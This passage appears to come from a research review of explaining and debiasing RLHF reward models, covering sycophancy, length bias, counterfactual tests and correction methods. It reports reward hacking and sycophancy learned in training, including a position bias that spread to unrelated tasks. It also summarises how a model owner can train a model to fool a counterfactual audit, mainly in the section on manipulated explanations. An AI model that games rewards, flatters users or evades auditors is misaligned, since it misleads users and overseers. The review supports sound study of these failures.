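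*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that larger models more often produced counterfactual edits that changed their own decisions. It also tested a prompt that guides the edit with a rationale. The resulting edits were smaller and agreed better with the evidence people considered relevant, but they changed the model's decision less often, so someone who judged the counterfactuals by reading them would have chosen the less faithful ones.

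### Human readers

Apparently no published study has asked people to use explanations to predict a preference model's choices. The closest evidence comes from question answering. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

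The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Sometimes they were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a plausible detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

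The same study casts doubt on using language models in place of human readers. Explanations raised the average accuracy of a weaker LLM reader by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. These averages cover more models and questions than the human study, and some of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to guess. But even on the questions that people answered, the LLM reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. RewardExplainer's choice-prediction score comes entirely from an LLM reader, so it is weak evidence of how well a person would do with the same descriptions.

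## Deciding which sensitivities are faults, and correcting them

Even a faithful explanation shows only what a preference model responds to, not whether it should respond that way. Calling a sensitivity a bias therefore requires a standard for how the model should judge. In the carpet example, the reward fell when a response became more polite. A developer who wants a courteous chatbot would call that a fault, while one who wants terse technical answers might not mind.

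One way to decide whether a sensitivity is a fault is to have people compare the responses and see which they prefer. But people disagree, and they sometimes like things that don't serve them well, such as flattery. An LLM judge costs less than human raters, and Wang and colleagues relied on one in their search for biases, but it can share the faults of the model it is checking. A written policy can settle a case regardless of what people prefer. If it forbids help with illegal gambling, rewarding advice on picking a winning fighting dog is a fault no matter how many people like the advice. But someone has to interpret the policy, and it may not cover the case or may be wrong about it.

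### Comparing a model's preferences with people's

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used human votes to examine five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues to make a test pair for each question, with the attribute stronger in one version than in the other. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority vote was taken as the standard. Crowd workers voted on every attribute except vagueness, where the questions required expertise and the researchers voted themselves.

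The study reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority. Both are needed because a model could prefer lists as often as people do but in the wrong cases.

The four reward models in the study preferred the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people did so in 33.7 percent. The models preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, compared with 20.9 percent for people. A model can therefore reject jargon more often than not and still favour it too often by human standards. The models preferred lists 89.5 percent of the time, and people did so at roughly the same rate. Across all five attributes, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs.

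Three LLM judges, including GPT-4o, preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A researcher who used one of these judges as the standard could easily miss sycophancy in a reward model. All three judges are now old, but the risk applies to any judge that nobody has checked.

The human votes are also an unreliable standard for some attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a vote of two to one, leaving out pairs where neither response won a majority. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75 percent. The observed scores were 86 percent for vagueness, 81 for structure and 77 for jargon, but only 74 for sycophancy and 72 for length. For those last two attributes, a model that disagrees with the majority on a particular pair has not clearly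 made a mistake. The overall rate at which people prefer longer answers is better evidence, since it pools all the pairs.

To see where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. Annotators had chosen the list 65.5 percent of the time when only one response was a list, and the response with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one contained it. On the test pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that training turns weak patterns in the data into strong preferences.

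This may be true of jargon, but it doesn't explain all the results. The training data was most clearly imbalanced for structure, where the models agreed with people most. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlations in the training labels were close to those in people's judgements of the test pairs. The models' extra preference for long or vague answers probably comes from something else, such as the base model or attributes that accompany length and vagueness.

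### Training on counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the attribute and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They trained the reward models on the new pairs, with the original chosen response still marked as better. Each correction used 500 to 1,000 pairs.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the results varied greatly by attribute.

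| Attribute | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance.

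Even for jargon, the models may not have learned when people want it. Suppose a model prefers the jargon version at rate m and people do so at rate h, with no relation between which pairs they pick. They will then disagree at the rate

m(1 − h) + h(1 − m).

With h at 20.9 percent, lowering m from 47.5 to 21.7 percent reduces the expected disagreement from 48.5 to 33.5 percent, a fall of 15 points, compared with an observed fall of 17. For length, the same calculation gives an expected fall of 5 points, compared with an observed fall of 3.4. These results are about what we would expect if the models' preference for jargon and length had simply weakened across all comparisons.

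The training pairs make this more likely because the attribute appears only in the worse response. They include no question that calls for a technical term or a list. This does little harm if people nearly always dislike the attribute. But people favoured lists about as much as the models did, so the correction moved the models away from people's preferences.

Whether the correction for sycophancy was an improvement depends on the standard used to judge it. Before the correction, the reward models preferred the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did. The correction widened that gap, so it moved the models further from human votes. Under a written policy against flattery, the same change would count as an improvement.

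### Correctness as the standard

Fein and colleagues use questions with known answers instead of votes, and state in advance how a good reward model should rank the responses. They allow a model to be sensitive to length, as long as a correct answer's length doesn't make the model prefer an incorrect one.

They tested this on school maths problems with three answers each: a concise correct one, a verbose correct one and an incorrect one. The concise answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one, before and after the correction described below.

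| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant v2 (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Ai2 (AllenAI), Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

OpenAssistant's v2, one of the models that Jiang and colleagues compared, could not tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, and it chose verbose right answers only because it favoured long text. The four newer models often preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, which seems to have produced a bias against long answers. Some of the penalty may be deserved, though, because a small language model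 wrote the verbose versions and may have introduced mistakes or clumsy prose.

The correction works inside the model. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, h, from which its last layer computes the reward. Fein and colleagues average h over verbose answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then replace h with

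h − α(p · h)p,

where α is usually 1, which removes everything in h that lies along p. The correction needs only a few hundred examples and no retraining. It closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but only part of it for Skywork's Llama model. For v2, it removed the preference for long text and left a model that guesses. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

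After one of these corrections, Ai2's model was much better at accepting long correct answers, but the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 had risen from 0.37 to 0.44. Someone who wanted that correlation to be zero would say the model had got worse.

For uncertainty, the study's required order from best to worst is a direct correct answer, a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect answer and a direct incorrect answer. Opening the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Removing the direction for uncertainty almost eliminated this loss, but the newer models then often preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct one, which violates the required order. When these models could identify the right answer, they preferred its direct version at least 84 percent of the time before the correction and between 55.5 and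 76.5 percent of the time afterwards, depending on the model and test.

This kind of correction did not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a model judged correctly by itself, then added a suggestion from the user. The newer models agreed with wrong suggestions 24 to 58 percent of the time and with right ones 84 to nearly 100 percent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. This makes sense, because agreeing with the user is a fault only if the user is wrong, and a single direction for agreement does not encode whether the user is wrong.

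### Correcting biases that an explainer found

The corrections so far require someone to name the bias first. He and colleagues used RewardExplainer, their trained explainer, to find candidates. They ran it on 50 response pairs for each reward model and kept a description if it passed both intervention tests and the model's preference contradicted a human's. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the results. For one model, RM-Mistral-7B, this left six suspected biases:

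- padding an answer without adding substance
- using polished or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own context
- widening the scope beyond the question
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

A reward model's disagreement with a human is weak evidence that the behaviour described in the explanation is at fault. In the earlier equation example, showing the working raised the reward. If a human had preferred the other answer, the disagreement would have made showing the working a candidate bias, even though the fault was that the model missed the errors in the working.

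The last item on the list is the most doubtful. In the study's example, a user says a system's accuracy should be around 70 percent, varying by about 2 points between runs, and asks what to expect. The biased version adds that the result will stay near this estimate with "roughly 80–90% confidence". That figure is invented, so penalising it is reasonable. But training on such examples could also teach a model to penalise honest statements of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already do this.

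To build the training data, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to add each suspected bias to 500 rejected responses. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the chosen response was still better and that only the rejected one had the bias. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of about 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length limit. They mixed the remaining pairs with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and retrained each reward model. As a control, they also retrained each model on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

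RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, while JudgeBench tests general judging ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
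| | Targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The control, which used only ordinary pairs, produced 60 percent of the improvement on RewardHackBench for FsfairX and 71 percent for RM-Mistral-7B. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they beat ordinary pairs by 5.3 and 4.4 points. Skywork's model, the strongest of the three, gained about one point in total on RewardHackBench, and the targeted pairs' advantage over ordinary pairs was too small to mean much without repeated runs. General judging ability fell slightly for two of the three models.

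The experiment shows that the six descriptions are useful for making training data, but not that each one describes a real bias. To test whether each does, the researchers could train on one suspected bias at a time, or compare the six with six other plausible descriptions that failed the intervention tests.

### Editing the reward head

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, start from a fixed list of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They change only the reward head, the last layer, which computes the reward as w · h plus a constant. Their method has three stages:

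1. A small network learns to measure each attribute from the reward model's internal numbers, using natural differences between responses and, for most attributes, controlled rewrites. It also learns a separate measure for changes that all the rewrites share, so that it does not mistake the rewriter's habits for an attribute.
2. For each attribute, the method finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. It then replaces w with w − λ(w · C / C · C)C. If λ is 1, moving along C no longer changes the reward, and if λ is 0.5, the effect is half as large. The method picks the λ that changes the rewards most without reducing accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a set amount.
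3. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they influence the rewards there, and applies up to four of the edits. It does not need to know which responses people preferred.

The third stage measures influence, not error, so the method could still select length for removal if longer answers in a dataset were better. Whoever wrote the list therefore decides which attributes are faults.

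Liu and colleagues compared the edits with fine-tuning on rewrites of the same kinds of attributes. These are average accuracies for five reward models.

| | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned on attribute rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| Edited reward head | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The edits clearly did better than fine-tuning, but results on the first two benchmarks don't show whether the edits removed a bias or reversed it. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting, so a model that always chose the shorter response would score 100 percent. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better response always has the plainer style. The limit on lost accuracy in the second stage gives some protection against reversal, but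 testing on the opposite kind of pair would be more direct.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) changes how much each existing training pair counts and leaves the responses as they are, which avoids the side effects of rewriting them. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose by 14.2 points. But the researchers chose their settings based on RM-Bench results, so the gain is probably smaller on other tests.

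*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a better design, with separate scores for pairs in which the preferred response has more of the attribute and pairs in which it has less. Two earlier corrections for length often improved accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred response but reduced accuracy on pairs with a longer one. The paper's own method, which adjusts selected neurons, avoided this trade-off for length, but its correction for a bias about paragraphs reduced accuracy on the pairs it was meant to improve.

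### Whether the problem moves elsewhere

A correction can work as intended on one attribute and make another worse. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, calls this bias substitution and demonstrates it in RLHF. A penalty on length made a language model's responses shorter, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Once length stops earning reward, training may favor another attribute that still does.

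Lamparth also proves that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all give identical results on a fixed set of test responses, even when the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. Suppose two corrected reward models give the same score to every test response, but one would add 3 points for the phrase "I am absolutely certain". If no test response contains the phrase, comparing scores with true quality cannot distinguish the models. A language model trained with the reward model that favours the phrase may learn to use it constantly.

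Most of the debiasing results above come from fixed test sets, so they can't rule this out, but they do contain some evidence about side effects. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained models on length, jargon and vagueness together, the models improved on all three by about as much as when trained on each separately, so these corrections did not undo one another. However, He and colleagues found that retraining on ordinary pairs raised every model's overall score on RewardHackBench but lowered its score in the sycophancy category by 2.4 to 5.2 points. The targeted pairs reversed that loss for two models, but Skywork's model remained 2.4 points below its starting score.

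Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the models' responses.

| Language model | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
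| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the edited reward, both models were less verbose and less sycophantic than with the original, and their quality was similar or better. This is good evidence that fixing the length problem did not create a flattery problem. But the grades don't separately cover overconfidence or factual accuracy, which both got worse under the length penalty in Lamparth's experiment.

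A developer who corrects one attribute should therefore measure the others again, including on pairs where the corrected attribute belongs in the better response. The developer should then train a language model with the corrected reward and repeat the measurements on its responses, which may contain behaviour absent from the original test set.

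## What local explanations cannot show

Contrastive explanations can mislead even when the investigator has chosen sensible attributes and the rewriter changes each one without altering anything else. The reward model may respond to combinations of attributes, its preference may change with a second, equally careful rewrite, and it may behave differently on another prompt. Even a correct account of the reward model may be a poor guide to what a language model trained with it will learn.

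### When one attribute can replace another

In this invented example, a reward model gives response A 2 points if it cites a source or gives steps, and 0 if it does neither. A does both, and its rival scores 1. Deleting either the source or the steps leaves A's score at 2, because the other remains. Deleting both lowers it to 0 and flips the preference. An investigator who changes one attribute at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the preference depends on A having at least one of them. Measuring changes in reward instead of flips would not help, because neither single deletion changes the reward.

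The same rule gives the opposite result for a rejected response with neither feature. It scores 0, and adding either a source or steps raises its reward to 2 and makes it win, so each feature looks decisive. This may be another reason Jiang and colleagues found such weak correlations between their chosen-side and rejected-side rankings.

To detect the problem, an investigator has to remove two features together and calculate the interaction,

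I = r(A) − r(A without the source) − r(A without the steps) + r(A without either).

If the two features contributed independently, the interaction term I would be 0. Here it is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, notes that its main experiment cannot identify interactions because it changes one factor at a time. The study therefore also analyses a full grid of 24 combinations of task, perspective, role and sentiment in seven models. The largest two-factor interaction was between task and sentiment, and it was about six times as large in some models as in others.

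Testing combinations quickly multiplies the work.

| Tested for 15 attributes | Rewrites per response |
|---|---|
| Each attribute alone | 15 |
| Every pair | 105 |
| Every group of three | 455 |
| Every possible combination | 32,767 |

Testing all 105 pairs in both responses would take 210 extra rewrites and cost about 25 cents at the price Reber and colleagues paid, so money is not the main obstacle. I depends on three rewrites instead of one, so it needs about three times as many repetitions for the same precision. With a 5 percent false-positive rate, about 5 of the 105 pairs would also appear to interact by chance. Testing pairs may not be enough either. If an example could also replace the source or the steps, and A contained all three, deleting any two would still leave its reward at 2.

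Testing features as a group takes fewer tests than trying every combination. The investigator removes all 15 features at once and, if the preference flips, puts them back one at a time. If a feature restores the original preference, the investigator takes it out again, and otherwise leaves it in. After 16 tests, only the source and the steps are still missing, so they are a pair whose joint removal flips the preference. This method works if adding a feature never lowers the reward, but it finds only one such group when there may be several. It also requires features that a rewriter can remove and restore. A rewriter can do this with a source or a list of steps, but cannot remove all clarity, relevance and coherence from a response and keep it readable.

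### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a score among the features. The investigator adds the features to a bare response in every possible order and averages how much adding each one changes the score. In the example, the source adds 2 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1, as is that of the steps. These values correctly show that both features matter, but two quite different rules would give the same values.

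| Rule | Reward with neither, one or both | Shapley value of each | Interaction | A without one feature, against a rival scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0, 2, 2 | 1 | −2 | Wins |
| Each adds a point | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | Ties |
| Both are necessary | 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | Loses |

*TT-FSI* (2026) explains that Shapley values cannot capture interactions because each feature gets a separate score and the scores are added together. Shapley interaction scores can distinguish the three rules, but calculating them exactly requires the reward for every combination of attributes. For 15 attributes, that is 32,768 rewards, including the original.

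Approximate methods rely on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter. For 100 features, *SPEX* (2025) needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions among up to five features, far fewer than an exhaustive search would need. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced that number about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They hide random subsets of the words in an input, record the model's output each time, fit decision trees to the results and read the important interactions off the trees. This works because when a group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually have strong effects too.

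Random combinations can also reveal features that substitute for each other. Across all four versions of response A, adding the source raises the average reward from 1 to 2, even though deleting it from the full response has no effect. But the method could miss a preference for consistency. If a reward model gives higher scores when the opening and the ending are both formal or both casual, making either one formal has no effect on average. Butler and colleagues tested the method by hiding words, sentences and image patches rather than by rewriting attributes, so it is unclear how well their savings would carry over to reward models.

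### Several rewrites, several verdicts

Jiang and colleagues produce one rewrite for each attribute and response. Another rewrite could follow the instruction just as faithfully and lead to a different verdict. For instance, a rewriter could make response A less clear by using longer sentences or by shuffling the steps, and the reward model might penalise only the shuffling. Reber and colleagues point out that some such ambiguity is unavoidable when measuring causal effects.

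A better summary is a flip probability for each attribute in each comparison:

flip probability = rewrites that reverse the preference ÷ all rewrites for that attribute.

In the carpet example, the margin was 1.5. Suppose that rewrites making A less clear lower its reward by 1.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 34 percent of the rewrites flip the preference. An investigator with one rewrite would report a semifactual two times in three and a counterfactual otherwise. Ten rewrites give only a rough estimate, since 3 flips out of 10 are compatible with any flip probability from about 11 to 60 percent. The mean and spread of a reward model's rewards add useful detail.

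The preference flip rate averages over comparisons, so a rate of 50 percent could mean that half the comparisons flip whichever rewrite the investigator uses, or that the outcome of every comparison depends on the rewrite. The investigator can distinguish these cases only by using repeated rewrites to estimate the flip probability of each comparison.

Reporting every rewrite also prevents cherry-picking, because someone who keeps generating rewrites until one succeeds can produce a counterfactual for almost any attribute.

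Repeated rewrites from one model may all depend on the same interpretation of the instruction, so using several rewriters is better. Wang and colleagues found that three rewriters gave roughly consistent changes in reward for formatting features such as bold type and lists. For each bias on their final list, they tested significance separately for each rewriter, then checked whether the effect held for a minimum number of rewriters. These results are averages over many prompts for narrow attributes, so verdicts on a single pair for an attribute as broad as clarity probably vary more between rewriters.

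When a language model gives its verdict in words, the same counterfactual can succeed or fail depending on what else is in the conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* compares answers to the same altered inputs with and without the earlier instructions in the conversation. On one task, a Mistral model gave the intended answer to 84 percent of its counterfactuals without those instructions and to 32 percent with them. On a task using survey data, another Mistral model did so for 37 percent without the instructions and 85 percent with them. These shifts are a good reason to test each counterfactual in a new conversation, which Mayne and colleagues consider essential.

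### Beyond the pair that was tested

A fluent rewrite can still be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, chatbots rarely write a careful guide to carpet stains that includes one sentence recommending toxic gas. The reward model's score for such a text may not reflect how it scores the harmful responses that chatbots actually write.

Reward models can be much less reliable on unfamiliar text, even when nobody has edited it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models for use with one small language model. A reward model trained on responses from other sources ranked 76.2 percent of pairs from those sources correctly, but only 58.7 percent of pairs written by the language model itself. A reward model trained on the language model's own responses ranked 63.0 percent of the pairs from other sources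 correctly and 66.0 percent of the language model's own. The study used another reward model in place of people to decide which rankings were correct. A sensitivity measured on GPT-4o's rewrites may likewise differ on the responses that the reward model will score during training.

A reward model's behaviour can also change from one prompt to the next. NCSOFT's model rewarded "the hell" in the dog-fight case but usually rejected it in the wider test. General research on local explanations gives more reasons for caution, though much of it concerns numerical data and only some of it applies to rewritten text.

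*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model's owner could deceive an auditor. Suppose a lender secretly wants to favour men. For each refused applicant, the auditor uses a search algorithm to look for a small change that would get them accepted, called a counterfactual, and checks that men and women need changes of similar size. The lender trains the model so that the search usually stops at a large change. But a small adjustment to a man's details, such as adding half a year to his age, makes the search start from a slightly different place and find a much smaller one.

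In the most successful test, on data about crime in US communities, the adjustment reduced the average distance for the favoured group from 35.3 to 1.8. The adjusted model was 80.9 percent accurate, compared with 81.2 percent for an ordinary model. With other search methods and a credit dataset, the distance fell by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5.

The attack assumes that the model's owner is dishonest and knows the auditor's method, that the inputs are numerical, and that the search moves step by step according to the model's output. Jiang and colleagues' rewriter finishes its text before the reward model scores it, so there is no such search to manipulate. But the counterfactual a method finds may still be far from the closest one, and a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it. A published list of 15 attributes and a known rewriter would make such training easier. Slack and colleagues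 found that starting the search from a randomly altered input reduced the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2, though the model was also less accurate in that test. For text, an investigator could paraphrase the response before rewriting it, and keep some attributes and rewriters private.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that score how much each feature contributes to an output. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

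- **Completeness:** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** If the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get by itself.

SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input.

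Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Let p be the probability of the right conclusion when the output rises, and q the probability when it falls, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves the same total. The scores can fail this badly because they also depend on the model's output for baseline inputs, which may be far from the input being explained. Two models can behave in opposite ways near that input and still get the same score if they also differ elsewhere.

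The theorem assumes a feature that varies continuously, baseline inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with simple behaviour elsewhere. Most neural networks meet the last condition. An attribute that is only present or absent doesn't meet the first, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values for attributes. But Shapley values fail in a similar way for the three rules in the earlier table, which have identical Shapley values but give different results when a feature is removed. On eight real datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

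Their alternative is to ask a specific question and query the model repeatedly. To find out whether a feature affects the output at all, they sample n values of it from a range of width δ. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the effect at least 92 percent of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features together.

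Rewriting a response and scoring it again is a direct query of this kind, so the result supports the basic approach of contrastive explanation over methods like SHAP. But the guarantee does not apply here, because nobody knows a useful value of L for text, where adding "never" can reverse the meaning, or can sample evenly from all the ways to make a response clearer.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite orders. A ranking that places one feature above the other must either be wrong about one of the models or change between them. Someone explaining one fixed reward model can give up stability, because the ranking only has to fit that model. The result matters more to a developer who retrains a reward model and expects an old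 ranking of clarity and coherence to remain correct.

### How the model computes its reward

Rewriting a response also doesn't show how a reward model computes the reward internally. Suppose two models both give a lower reward when a rewrite removes a response's source. One might respond to the format of a citation, and the other to whether the source fits the claim. A fake citation could distinguish them, but only if the investigator thought to try one. The difference matters to a developer who wants to edit the model's internal representations instead of retraining it.

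Rewriting can still provide a starting point for research on the mechanism. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) creates pairs of answers that differ in features such as an added academic citation or a few extra transitional phrases, and combines them with interventions inside the LLM judge. Butler and colleagues describe identifying the inputs that matter as a first step towards learning how a model uses them. They applied their method inside Llama 3.1 8B by switching off combinations of attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They could remove more heads when they accounted for interactions than when they scored each head separately, so one-at-a-time tests can mislead inside a model as well.

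### What a language model learns from the reward

A language model trained on a reward model need not pick up all its preferences. RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Lamparth explains, the best solution to this trade-off is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of writing response y, π* is the probability after ideal training, and β is the strength of the penalty. The result therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the reward.

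Suppose an attribute adds 1 point to the reward and changes nothing else, and β is 0.2. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the attribute by e⁵, or about 148. If 1 percent of the starting model's responses have the attribute, 60 percent will have it afterwards. If one in a million has it, the share rises to only 0.015 percent. A larger reward could in theory make such a rare attribute common, but training can reinforce only what the model writes. If training samples 100,000 responses, there is a 90 percent chance that none has the attribute. Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces may therefore have little effect on a language model that almost never writes them.

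Razin and colleagues describe a related limit in terms of reward variance, which measures how much the rewards differ among a language model's own responses to a prompt. They prove that training is slow if this variance is low, even for a reward model that ranks every response correctly. An attribute that adds b points to a share p of the responses, independently of everything else, contributes

b²p(1 − p)

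to the variance. This is zero if all the responses have the attribute or none do. A reward model could be extremely sensitive to dangerous advice and still teach nothing about it to a language model that never gives any.

In one set of experiments with small language models, the reward model that produced the most improvement varied with the starting model. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the same unedited reward model made Qwen3-4B much more verbose but Llama-3.2-3B only slightly more so.

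A sensitivity can also have no visible effect until something else changes. In Lamparth's experiment with a length penalty, Llama-3.2-3B trained with Skywork-V2-8B kept its starting levels of expressed confidence and factual accuracy when the penalty was zero. With the strongest penalty, average confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Lamparth attributes this to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. An investigator who had found, by rewriting responses, that the reward model scores hedging lower could not have predicted from that alone whether training would make the language model overconfident.

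A language model can also apply what it learned from a reward more widely than the reward itself applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often partly because of training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which gave unusually high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Local explanations of the reward for "Nerdy" responses could have revealed the preference for these metaphors, but not how far the habit would spread.

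*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) found a similar effect in a controlled experiment. Language models learned to pick option A during biased training on maths questions, and several, but not all, then picked A more often on unrelated questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

### What a single case can still contribute

Jiang and colleagues claim only that their perturbed responses describe a reward model's local behaviour, but a single local case can disprove a general claim about the model. For example, v2 gave a higher reward to advice on picking a winning fighting dog, which shows that it does not always penalise help with illegal gambling. A case without a fault is much weaker evidence about the model's general behaviour. If an investigator examines 100 randomly chosen comparisons and finds no fault, the true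 fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

A single case can also lead researchers to a better hypothesis than the one they started with, as the invented quotations did for Wang and colleagues. They therefore recommend reading the response pairs as well as the attribute descriptions.

Before running a wider test, the investigator should settle the attribute's definition and choose new prompts, so that the case that suggested the fault does not also count as evidence for it. A further test can show whether the fault is likely to affect training. The language model writes, say, 16 responses to each prompt, and the investigator compares how often the attribute appears in the highest-scoring response with how often it appears in all 16. If the attribute almost never appears, the fault is probably less urgent for that language model. If it is much more common in the highest-scoring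 responses, training is likely to reinforce it. Lamparth recommends using at least two starting models and also measuring length, confidence and sycophancy.
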